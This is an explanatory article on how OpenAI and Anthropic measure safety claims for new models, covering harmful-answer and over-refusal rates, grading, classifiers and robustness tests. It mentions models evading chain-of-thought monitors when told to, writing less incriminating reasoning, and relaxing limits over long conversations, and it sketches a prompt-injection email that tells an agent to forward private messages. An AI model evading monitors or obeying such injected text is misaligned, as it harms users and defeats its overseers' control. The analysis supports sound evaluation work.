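# What frontier developers mean when they call a new model safer

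## What launch announcements claim and the documents behind them

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. Two of them, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now make statements about safety when they release a major model. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 "our safest model yet in terms of avoiding reckless actions" in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" in the model's *Safety overview* (September 2026).

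Both sentences are narrower than they look. Anthropic's goes on to specify actions with side effects that are hard to reverse, such as a model working on a computer by itself and deleting files that nobody has backed up. OpenAI's "higher-risk scenarios" are mostly conversations. They include difficult requests from real users, requests from red-teamers (people whose job is to provoke bad answers), and exchanges where the danger is visible only from the context.

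Some press coverage widened the claim from "aligned" to "safest". According to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*, the company calls Astra its "most intelligent and safest model to date". In writing, OpenAI used "aligned", which roughly means that a model does what its users and developers intend, especially when it acts on its own. A post on the company's developer forum, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, calls it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* kept that wording. "Safest" appears in neither the launch post nor the safety overview. Someone may have used it on the press call that the Fast Company reporter joined, but he doesn't name a speaker.

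A model can follow its users' intentions better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous when it fails or when someone misuses it, because it can do more. OpenAI opens its safety overview by rating Astra's hacking ability "Critical".

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Developers train a model in stages. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI first pre-trained GPT-4 to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text. It then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers they prefer.

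To train refusals more precisely, OpenAI used another model as a grader. The grader received the prompt, GPT-4's answer and a rubric written by people, and could classify the answer as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style (an evasive one, for instance), an answer with disallowed content, or a safe answer that did not refuse. OpenAI rewarded GPT-4 for refusing prompts known to be harmful and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. More recent models such as Astra also write out their reasoning at length, in a chain of thought, before they answer, and OpenAI trains them to work through its rules there.

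This later training seems to change a model's conduct more than its abilities. OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pre-training, and that the version without human feedback did as well on average on multiple-choice questions as the finished one. Exam questions are very different from weapons recipes, but the finding is consistent with the general worry that a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation built to draw out that knowledge and get help the model was trained not to give.

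Developers' policies determine what counts as a bad answer. A usage policy sets rules for customers. In *Our approach to AI safety*, for example, OpenAI forbids the use of its technology to generate hateful, harassing, violent or adult content, among other categories. Developers also have policies for the model's own answers, and their tests depend on these. OpenAI's main measure for Astra checks that the model's responses and actions are "not disallowed according to our safety policies". "Safe" here therefore means within OpenAI's rules, and a company could change its score by rewriting its rules, without changing the model.

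Safeguards are protections around a model, separate from its trained behaviour. The most common are classifiers, smaller systems that screen a model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5 let the model look for security flaws in source code but block requests to write exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8 by default. Security professionals in the company's verification programme get a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions, so protections can differ between customers using the same model.

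For Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions when it uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. Some protections combine checks outside the model with trained behaviour. For example, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more readily when the company's account checks have flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

### Launch posts and system cards

A launch post is the announcement on the company's website, and most of it is sales material. Anthropic's post for Opus 5 begins with benchmark results and cost, continues with about two dozen customer testimonials, and then has a short section on "Alignment and safety". The "safest model yet" sentence is in the paragraph headed "Alignment". The paragraph headed "Safety" instead offers the reassurance that Opus 5 is less able, in that it does not advance the frontier in risky abilities and remains behind Anthropic's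 Mythos 5 in biology research and offensive hacking.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, follows a similar plan, with customer quotes, prices and long tables of scores. It also has a six-row table of alignment results, but only the row on computer use includes figures for another company's models, which is weak support for the claim "most aligned in the world". OpenAI acknowledges, in a section on alignment and deployment before the tables, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

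A system card is the longer report that a developer publishes with a model, giving its test results, safeguards and risk judgements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with the seven points of the safety overview, then covers training, the controls on Astra inside the company, and the tests by category. OpenAI published the card on 3 September and revised it on the 9th, 22nd and 29th. It corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests after finding a misconfiguration, and expanded its account of the limitations of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI may therefore have withdrawn figures quoted from the launch-day version.

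System cards contain far more detail about how a model performed than about how the company made it. OpenAI attached GPT-4's system card to a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. The company cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding them.

In most cases the developer writes the policy, collects the prompts, runs the model and chooses the grader, which is often another AI system. Anthropic's "most aligned" claim for Opus 5 comes from an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI system tests another in many scenarios and a grader scores the tested system's conduct. Outsiders help with some tests. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, which builds tools for attacking AI systems, on some of Astra's tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task).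 Anthropic evaluated Opus 5's biology and hacking abilities with government and private-sector partners.

OpenAI ran one blind comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with human judges. It gave labellers 5,214 prompts from real users, each with one answer from each model in shuffled order. The labellers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. But OpenAI had first removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so the comparison measured usefulness rather than safety.

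### The seven points about Astra

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra is a good place to see how much one page can put under the heading of safety. Its points make claims of three kinds:

- **Product safety** concerns the model's dealings with the people who use it: whether it gives harmful answers, refuses reasonable requests or lets an attacker trick it.
- **Alignment** concerns whether the model, when it acts for someone, stays within what that person and the developer have authorised.
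- **Catastrophic risk** concerns abilities that could cause harm on a very large scale, such as breaking into many well-defended computer systems, and the protections against their use. Developers track these with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that they define in advance and at which they promise stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds, including "Critical", belong to its Preparedness Framework.

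| Point | Subject | Kind of claim | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacking ability | Catastrophic risk | Ability has risen; OpenAI has strengthened its protections |
| 2 | Resistance to jailbreaks | Product safety, with a bearing on catastrophic risk | Improvement |
| 3 | Respect for security boundaries and authorised scope | Alignment | Improvement |
| 4 | Monitoring of Astra's actions in customers' hands | Alignment | A wider safeguard; no comparison of models |
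| 5 | Monitorability | Alignment | Decline |
| 6 | Prompt injection; conduct in browsing and office work | Product safety and alignment | Improvement |
| 7 | Challenging requests, needless refusals, users under 18 | Product safety | Improvement |

OpenAI reports in four of the points that Astra itself has improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one that its monitorability has got worse. Monitorability is how easily overseers can detect misconduct, here by reading a model's chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what it writes there, is less likely to include anything incriminating, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI stresses that the finding rests largely on such adversarial tests. The finding still matters for the alignment improvement in point 3, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways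 to learn why it behaved well.

Some safety claims fit more than one category. OpenAI's jailbreak prompts cover biological and cybersecurity risks as well as violence, so better resistance to them helps against both ordinary misuse and the worst kinds. In a post for business customers, OpenAI put "our most aligned model yet" under a heading about safety and control. It supported the claim with a test of whether Astra exposes confidential information, shares a dashboard too widely or deletes data, which a manager would probably call accidents at work.

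The catastrophic-risk claim is less ambiguous. OpenAI writes that a dangerous ability has grown and that it has built stronger protections in response. It does not write in any of the seven points that Astra poses a lower risk of catastrophe than GPT-5.6 Sol, and its use of "safer" in point 7 is not a judgement about whether the protections have grown enough.

### An early example: GPT-4

Launch claims about safety predate Astra. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it had spent six months making the model "safer and more aligned". On the same page, it reported that GPT-4 was "82% less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content" than GPT-3.5 and 40% more likely to produce factual responses "on our internal evaluations".

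The 82% is a relative reduction, and OpenAI's sentence gives no starting rate, so the same figure could apply to very different products. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of every 100 disallowed requests, GPT-4 would have answered about 7. If GPT-3.5 had answered only 1 in 100, GPT-4 would have answered about 1 in 550.

The system card charts how often GPT-4 and two earlier models behaved incorrectly, and OpenAI explains in the caption that the prompts were a "challenging set" that tried to elicit unsafe answers. The 82% probably comes from the same prompts, in which case it doesn't show how often GPT-4 would misbehave in ordinary use. For toxic language, OpenAI published the rates for both models. On RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for measuring how readily a model produces such language, GPT-4 gave toxic output 0.73% of the time and GPT-3.5 did so 6.48% of the time. That is a relative fall of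 about 89%, and the rates also show that toxic output was uncommon from either model.

OpenAI was franker about the limits of its safety measures in the *GPT-4 System Card* than on the product page. The card said that the measures changed GPT-4's behaviour and prevented certain kinds of misuse, but were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". The 82% figure was repeated more widely than that caveat. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* gave the figure without the words "on our internal evaluations". *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, credited it to the technical report and also left out that it came from internal evaluations.

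### Four blanks to fill in

A claim that a model is safer is incomplete until the reader knows which model it is safer than, in which configuration, on which test, and against which harm.

Developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. OpenAI's baseline was GPT-3.5 in 2023 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. Even then, the name may cover more than one version. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures may come from later versions of a model than the one it launched. It also says in the launch post that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its API, in Codex (its coding agent) and in ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly.

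**Configuration tested.** A developer can test a model with or without its safeguards. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests on harmful requests without system-level safeguards to see the model's underlying behaviour, but ran the tests for users under 18 with teen protections in place. Point 7 relies on both sets of results, so "safer" there refers to two different set-ups.

OpenAI built its main set of challenging prompts around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Anthropic's audit of Opus 5 puts a model through scenarios and scores its behavior. A gain on either test is evidence about the kind of situation that test covers, but how far the gain carries over to other situations is uncertain.

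**Which harm.** For GPT-4 the harm was disallowed content, for Opus 5 it was reckless action with lasting side effects, and for Astra's point 7 it was mainly harmful answers in conversation, including replies to people who show signs of planning violence or self-harm. With all four blanks filled in, OpenAI's sentence means roughly that, on hard prompts from real use and from red-teamers, Astra stays within OpenAI's policies more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does in most of the tests without outside safeguards. This is useful to know about a chatbot, but it doesn't measure how well Astra can break into a computer system.

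## Harmful answers and needless refusals

When a company claims that its chatbot gives safer answers, it is mostly counting two kinds of mistake. The model can help with something harmful, or it can refuse a request that was perfectly all right. Developers test for these on separate sets of prompts, and each set produces its own rate:

- harmful help rate = harmful requests on which the model gives harmful help ÷ all harmful requests in the test
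- over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model declines ÷ all harmless requests in the test

For harmful answers, Anthropic publishes a harmless response rate, which is 100% minus the harmful help rate. OpenAI's near equivalent is the safe completion rate, the share of test cases in which the model stays within the company's policies.

A developer can easily eliminate either harmful answers or needless refusals by ignoring the other. A program that answered every request with "I can't help with that" would have a harmless response rate of 100%, but its over-refusal rate would also be 100%. A model that never refused would have an over-refusal rate of zero, but it would give anyone who asked instructions for making any poison it knew how to make.

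Academic researchers built some of the early tests for needless refusal. Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest in 2023, with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look alarming, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). OR-Bench followed in 2024 and used language models to produce about 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Anthropic's current tests work on the same principle. Their harmless prompts are all on sensitive subjects, where a cautious model is most likely to refuse needlessly, so an over-refusal rate of 0.3% applies to sensitive questions. The rate for everyday requests, such as tidying up a spreadsheet, is presumably much lower.

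### The making of a score

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the clearest account of how a harmless response rate comes about. Both names refer to the same model. Anthropic offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, only to people and organisations it has vetted.

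Anthropic tests 16 policy areas based on its Usage Policy, including illegal drugs, disordered eating and targeted violence. OpenAI's categories include threatening hate speech, advice on non-violent crime, and personal data. The headline score pools every area, so it depends on the mix of prompts. If one developer's test has many prompts on a subject that models handle badly and another's has few, the first developer will publish a lower score even when the two models behave identically.

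Some of the test prompts clearly break the policy, and others touch on the same subjects but deserve an answer. The headline rates come from single messages. For longer conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a fictional user's personality, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user and tries to steer the conversation gradually towards something harmful. Anthropic then reports the share of conversations in which the model under test behaved appropriately throughout.

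Anthropic runs the single-message prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and its main tables combine the results into one figure. A weakness in Hindi, for example, could go unnoticed if the average is good.

The tester also has to choose a version of the product. Anthropic reports two:

- the model as developers reach it through the API, the interface for building Claude into other software, with no system prompt (a system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's conversation);
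- the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, with a nearly final version of the site's system prompt, which includes safety instructions.

Both figures leave out the extra protections that Anthropic applies in live use, such as automatic checks on conversations as they happen, so neither describes exactly what a customer gets.

A grader then judges each answer. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the graders are language models that check whether the output breaks the relevant OpenAI policy. A grader's strictness can affect the score as much as the model's behaviour does. Anthropic describes its single-message grading as deliberately conservative, because it wants to see a wide variety of possible failures, and this lowers its published score.

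The last step is arithmetic. The developer divides the number of harmless answers by the number of prompts and adds a margin for chance. For a rate p measured on n independent answers, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 10,000 answers and a rate of 95%, the margin of error is about 0.43 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many answers. The margin covers only random variation from sampling. The score could move by much more if the developer wrote different prompts, used a stricter grader or changed its policy.

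### From refusal to safe completion

A score like this depends on what the grader accepts as a safe answer, and OpenAI changed its approach to safe answers with GPT-5 in August 2025. Before then, OpenAI writes, developers had mostly trained models either to help as fully as possible or to refuse outright, depending on whether the safety policy allowed the prompt. This works well when bad intent is obvious, but badly when the user hides it or when the subject is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge serves both good and harmful purposes, as in much of biology and cybersecurity.

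Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A model that can only answer in full or refuse has to guess whether the person is a careful cleaner or a poisoner, and it will sometimes guess wrong. A decent answer for either person would name the combinations to avoid and recommend opening a window, but leave out the quantities and conditions that would produce the most gas.

OpenAI's safe completion approach trains the model to be as helpful as the policy permits. OpenAI judges the safety of what the model writes instead of sorting users into good and bad. Its grading rubric for GPT-4 already had a category for safe answers that weren't refusals, and safe completion became its main method of safety training with GPT-5.

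OpenAI's GPT-5 system card uses a measure called "not_unsafe", under which any response that contains nothing forbidden passes. That includes flat refusals, careful partial answers and full answers that meet this standard. A model can therefore raise its score without becoming more helpful, so readers need a separate measure of helpfulness.

OpenAI tested safe completion by comparing GPT-5's reasoning version with o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse, and by running controlled experiments. In both, it found that answers were safer, especially to dual-use prompts, that the remaining failures were less severe, and that the models were substantially more helpful. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in much more than its safety training. The fast version of GPT-5 also beat GPT-4o by a statistically significant margin on requests for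 illicit advice, both violent and non-violent. OpenAI credits this gain to safe completion, which it says helps a model deal with ambiguous intent.

The approach makes grading harder. Whether a model refused is fairly easy to judge, but whether it gave too much detail is often a matter of opinion. Judging answers one at a time can also miss a user who spreads a harmful project over several innocent-looking questions. The user's intent still matters, too. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations in which that intent is typically clear only from the whole exchange, and it expects the model to recognize it and try to calm the situation.

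Anthropic's definition is close to OpenAI's. An answer counts as harmless if it does not facilitate the harm the user asked for, so a model can pass by declining or by safely redirecting the user.

### Why OpenAI changed its test

OpenAI used to measure harmful answers with its Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation. By the time of GPT-5, recent models scored so close to perfect that the test was no longer useful for comparing them.

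If one model scores 99.8% on 1,000 prompts and another scores 99.9%, they differ by a single answer. In the GPT-5 card, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored slightly below o3 on one personal-data category and slightly above it on another, and OpenAI dismissed both differences as too small to mean anything.

OpenAI replaced the old set with a harder one, the Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced shortly before with its ChatGPT agent product. The benchmarks contain conversations in several languages, modelled on live use by customers, which the industry calls "production". Most of the conversations have many rounds of question and answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI published results on both sets and announced that it would soon drop the old one. A year later, it reported Astra's results on the Production Benchmarks.

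The new scores were far enough from perfect to show differences between models that a saturated test could easily have missed. On threatening hate speech, a small OpenAI model called o4-mini stayed within policy in only 72.4% of cases. The fast version of GPT-5 did about as badly, significantly worse than GPT-4o, and OpenAI promised to work on it.

OpenAI made the benchmark hard on purpose, so o4-mini's score of 72.4% does not mean that it mishandled more than a quarter of what people asked it about hate. If one conversation in 5,000 were as hard as those in the benchmark, a model that failed 20% of the hard ones and none of the rest would score 80% on the benchmark and fail one conversation in 25,000 in ordinary use.

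To work out the rate in ordinary use from the benchmark score, you would need to know how common the hard cases are and how the model does on the easy ones. OpenAI says it continues to monitor the same categories after launch, and that monitoring could supply that rate. The benchmark is better suited to comparing models, although a test built from an older model's failures is biased in favour of the newer one.

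### Fable 5.1 and Opus 5

Anthropic's September card shows how much the choice of set-up matters. Its single-message tables compare Fable 5.1 with four other Claude models from 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, are the direct predecessors of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic does not offer Mythos 5 on claude.ai, so that model has no claude.ai score. All margins are in percentage points.

| Model | Harmless response rate, API | Harmless response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal rate, API | Over-refusal rate, claude.ai |
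|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) | 0.09% (± 0.02) | 0.47% (± 0.08) |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) | 0.59% (± 0.05) | 1.54% (± 0.10) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) | 0.01% (± 0.01) | 0.59% (± 0.08) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | n/a | 0.03% (± 0.02) | n/a |

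Through the API, with no system prompt, Fable 5.1 has the lowest harmless response rate of the five models. It gave a harmful answer to about 53 of every 1,000 harmful requests, compared with about 37 for Opus 5. On claude.ai the order is reversed, with about 5 harmful answers per 1,000 from Fable 5.1 and about 15 from Opus 5. Both gaps are well outside the margins of error, so which of the two models is safer on this test depends on the set-up.

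With its claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 gives about 91% fewer harmful answers than without it, and Opus 5 gives about 60% fewer. The comparison on claude.ai therefore measures each model together with the prompt Anthropic had ready for it. Software companies that build on Fable 5.1 through the API don't get those instructions. Anthropic encourages them to write their own, particularly where users may be in distress or there is a risk to children.

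Most of the API shortfall against Opus 5 came from illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one test, it would not name a dose for an injection but described specifically how to make injecting safer.

It is debatable whether that is a failure. Many health services give this kind of advice, called harm reduction, because people who are going to inject drugs anyway are better off doing so with less risk of infection. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the flagged answers discouraged drug use, and that it graded conservatively, marking them down for the procedural detail. But the model can't distinguish a long-term user from a curious teenager, and both could get the same instructions. The shortfall reflects a real change in behaviour but probably overstates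 the added danger.

In its July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, Anthropic also attributed the model's slightly low API score to drugs and disordered eating. Opus 5 had sometimes given people personal numerical targets in conversations about disordered eating. Anthropic said then that it had seen this pattern in past releases, and it used nearly the same words in September, so the problem seems to have persisted through at least two launches and got worse in the second.

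There is also reason for caution about the claude.ai results. The same model, Fable 5, had a harmless response rate of 98.51% there in the July card and 99.54% in the September card. That gain of about one percentage point is as large as Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5. Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to "routine evaluation updates", but Opus 5's figure on claude.ai was the same in both cards. Fable 5.1 is also level with Fable 5 on this measure, so it improves on Opus 5 but not on its predecessor.

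The over-refusal figure of 0% also needs to be read with caution. It means that Fable 5.1 declined none of the harmless prompts in the API test. By a common rule of thumb, an event that never happens in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3 ÷ n. With 3,000 prompts, for example, that would be one in 1,000. Anthropic also counts only prompts the model declined to engage with, so an answer that buries the useful part under warnings would presumably pass. OpenAI does consider such warnings, and reports that Astra adds fewer "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" than earlier models.

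Single messages are also an easier test than long conversations. On child safety, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 99.90% of single harmful requests through the API, but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of longer conversations. The two figures use different grading, so length doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. When the user presented a request as an academic or historical exercise, it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak in the voice of an extremist. It still refused the most dangerous steps. In one set of tests, it helped with honest messaging for a social media campaign but refused to write the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the accounts look like independent people.

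Anthropic called the overall results "mixed" relative to Mythos 5. It replaced the model in November, as announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

### Moving the line and improving on both counts

A developer can reduce harmful answers by making a model refuse more often, without making it any better at telling harmful requests from innocent ones. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and refuses anything above 70. Some harmful requests look innocent and score below 70, and some innocent ones look harmful and score above it. If the developer lowers the threshold to 50, the model refuses more of both.

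With invented numbers, for 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the possibilities look like this:

| | Harmful requests it helps with | Harmless requests it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 20 |
| Old model with a lower line | 30 | 50 |
| New model | 30 | 15 |

Lowering the line halves the harmful answers but more than doubles the needless refusals. The new model also halves the harmful answers, and it refuses fewer harmless requests. A developer could truthfully announce "50% fewer harmful answers" in either case, so readers can't tell the two apart from that figure alone.

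OpenAI claims that Astra is a Pareto improvement on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, meaning that it is better on at least one measure and worse on none. OpenAI plots how often each model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and places Astra ahead of the other two models on both measures.

That is a stronger claim than saying only that the model gives fewer harmful answers. Safe completion also makes it more plausible, because a model that can give part of an answer has more options than one that can only refuse more or less often.

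The claim concerns two averages, though, and a model can improve on both while getting worse for some subject or group of users. OpenAI offers some reassurance, reporting that Astra did as well as or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across its tests with challenging prompts, and that a decline on hateful content in tests with images was not statistically significant. But the chart covers only harmful answers and needless refusals, and Astra was a Pareto improvement on those while becoming harder to monitor.

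In practice, reducing one error sometimes increases the other. Anthropic tested cyber-related requests in Claude Code, its coding tool, and found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI deliberately makes this trade for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so they should expect more needless refusals from Astra than the published averages suggest.

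Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 depend on the set-up. On claude.ai, it gives fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals than Opus 5, although the margins of error for refusals just overlap. Through the API, the results look more like a trade-off, with each model giving more harmful answers than the last but fewer needless refusals. Opus 4.8, an older model, had a harmless response rate of 97.46% and an over-refusal rate of 0.35% in the July card. Both rates were lower for Opus 5 and lower again for Fable 5.1, at 94.67% and 0%.

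Fewer needless refusals don't always come with more harmful answers, since Mythos 5 did better than Opus 5 on both measures. A change in the threshold for refusing doesn't explain the drug answers very well either, because Fable 5.1 did refuse in those cases and then kept talking. Still, an engineer who builds on the API and looks only at the over-refusal column would see steady progress and miss the harmful answers that came with it.

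### Refusals from outside the model

Anthropic measured the over-refusal rates above without the classifiers it runs in live use, so users of a model with a 0% rate can still have many requests blocked.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity. When they block a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes requests that deserved blocking, so it doesn't measure needless refusals alone, but it is far higher than the 0.01% over-refusal rate that Fable 5 has through the API without those safeguards.

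The harm of a false alarm here is easy to overlook because the user still gets an answer. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts that many users in July believed Fable 5 had become less capable. Outside testers found that the model had not changed and a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model under different safeguards, so comparing them gives a direct measure of the safeguards' effect on performance. According to paddo, Anthropic's benchmark table shows Fable 5.1 losing 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of how well AI systems carry out work through a computer's command line, because cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

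Anthropic has since released models with looser classifiers than Fable 5's. When it released Opus 5 in July, it expected the model's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. To check for needless blocks, Anthropic sampled real cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those fixing known security flaws. It then measured how many of these each set of classifiers would have stopped. Opus 5's classifiers would have stopped far fewer than Fable 5's, and they caught nearly the same share of harmful examples.

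However, part of the drop came from a change of policy. Fable 5's classifiers blocked searches of source code for security flaws, but Opus 5's allow them because programmers routinely run such searches to protect their own software. A looser rule reduces interventions even if the classifier is no better at recognising bad requests.

Anthropic still blocks searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the finished programs that outsiders usually have without the source code. It admits that some people have innocent reasons for this. But it defines a false positive as a use "the classifier is not intended to block", and because it intends to block these searches, blocking a researcher with good motives doesn't count as one. The researcher would probably still call it a needless refusal.

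Fable 5.1's classifiers stop less defensive work than Fable 5's did but more than Opus 5's do. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, which is the trade-off shown in the invented table. A buyer who compared only the over-refusal rates of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would rank them in the wrong order for security work.

In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

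A count of blocks has the same weakness as any single error rate. Suppose the old classifiers blocked 100 requests, 80 harmless and 20 harmful. A 55% fall leaves 45 blocks. If the classifiers still catch all 20 harmful requests, needless blocks have dropped from 80 to 25. If both kinds of block fell by 55%, the classifiers now catch only 9 of the 20 harmful requests. The 55% figure alone can't distinguish these cases, but Anthropic says that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would rule out the second.

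### Mild failures and severe ones

A harmless response rate counts every failure equally. A model's score drops as much for giving too much detail about clean needles as for explaining how to hide the abuse of a child. Critics can fairly object that such an average is a poor measure of the harm a model might do.

Weighting failures by severity can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, all of them mild, and another gives only 10, of which 2 are severe. Their harmless response rates are 95% and 99%, so the second model looks much safer. But if a severe failure is a hundred times as bad as a mild one, the first model's failures add up to 50 units of harm and the second's to 208. The hundredfold weight is arbitrary, and any developer that published a weighted score would have to defend its own choice of weight.

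Safe completion makes the objection more pressing, because OpenAI claims that it makes the remaining failures less severe, and a pass-or-fail rate doesn't measure severity. When the fast version of GPT-5 did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, OpenAI's researchers had to read the outputs to see how serious the failures were. They judged that the outputs broke the policy but were of low severity. They may well be right, but OpenAI was judging its own model, and readers of the card can't check the judgement.

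Developers partly address this by publishing results on some of the gravest subjects separately. Anthropic has its own tables for child safety and for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI tests Astra on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, chosen to resemble real high-risk situations, and reports significant gains on all of them. Separate tables at least keep hundreds of good answers about minor matters from hiding a bad result on a serious one.

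They also show that Fable 5.1's low API average had little to do with the most serious subjects. On single harmful requests about child safety, the model scored 99.90% through the API, against 100% for Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the nearly two-point shortfall in the overall average came from answers about drugs.

Even when a grave subject has its own table, every failure in it counts equally. Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 84% of the longer child safety conversations run through the API. The other 16% could in principle be anything from a clumsy phrase to real help for an abuser. Anthropic therefore includes a description by its policy experts. In some conversations, the model accepted an academic or protective framing and gave specific detail about grooming tactics. The experts considered this no real help to an abuser because the literature on preventing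 grooming already contains it.

Anthropic now also grades partial help more strictly in one area. In a new test on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, a model fails if it helps with any part of a harmful project, even if it doesn't complete the work. The test therefore doesn't distinguish partial help from complete help.

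## Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection

Robustness tests measure how well a model resists deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, while the tests described so far mostly measure how it responds to direct requests. In September 2026, OpenAI called Astra its "most robust frontier model to date" on its own jailbreak tests, and Anthropic called Fable 5.1 its most robust model on an outside test of prompt injection.

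### Who attacks whom

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the victim is usually someone outside the conversation, such as the owner of a computer the user plans to break into. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an assistant only for a summary of their inbox, where one email contains instructions to forward the last month of internal messages.

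Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences. A developer can suspend an account that keeps trying jailbreaks, but in an injection the account belongs to the victim. Injections are also easy to repeat, because an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without knowing who owns them. The danger depends on what the model has access to. A chatbot that can't open files or send messages can leak little, while an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) may be able to read private mail and forward it.

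OpenAI also tests "direct" prompt injection, in which users try to override the instructions of the company whose product they are using. For example, a customer might try to talk an airline's support bot out of its refund policy. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attacks in automated tests, which OpenAI considers saturated. Models still fail more often on indirect injection, where the instructions come from a third party.

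### Fixed sets of attacks

The simplest way to measure robustness is to run the same attack prompts on every model and count how many each one resists. StrongREJECT, which Alexandra Souly and colleagues published in 2024, was an influential early test of this kind. It graded answers on how specific and convincing they were, because many supposed jailbreaks had turned out to produce useless answers. OpenAI reported StrongREJECT scores in several system cards in 2024 and 2025.

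To test Astra, OpenAI instructed AI attackers to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. The attackers included GPT-Red, a system OpenAI built to find weaknesses in its other models. OpenAI then used these prompts to measure how often each model refused to give unsafe help, with the safeguards used in live products switched off.

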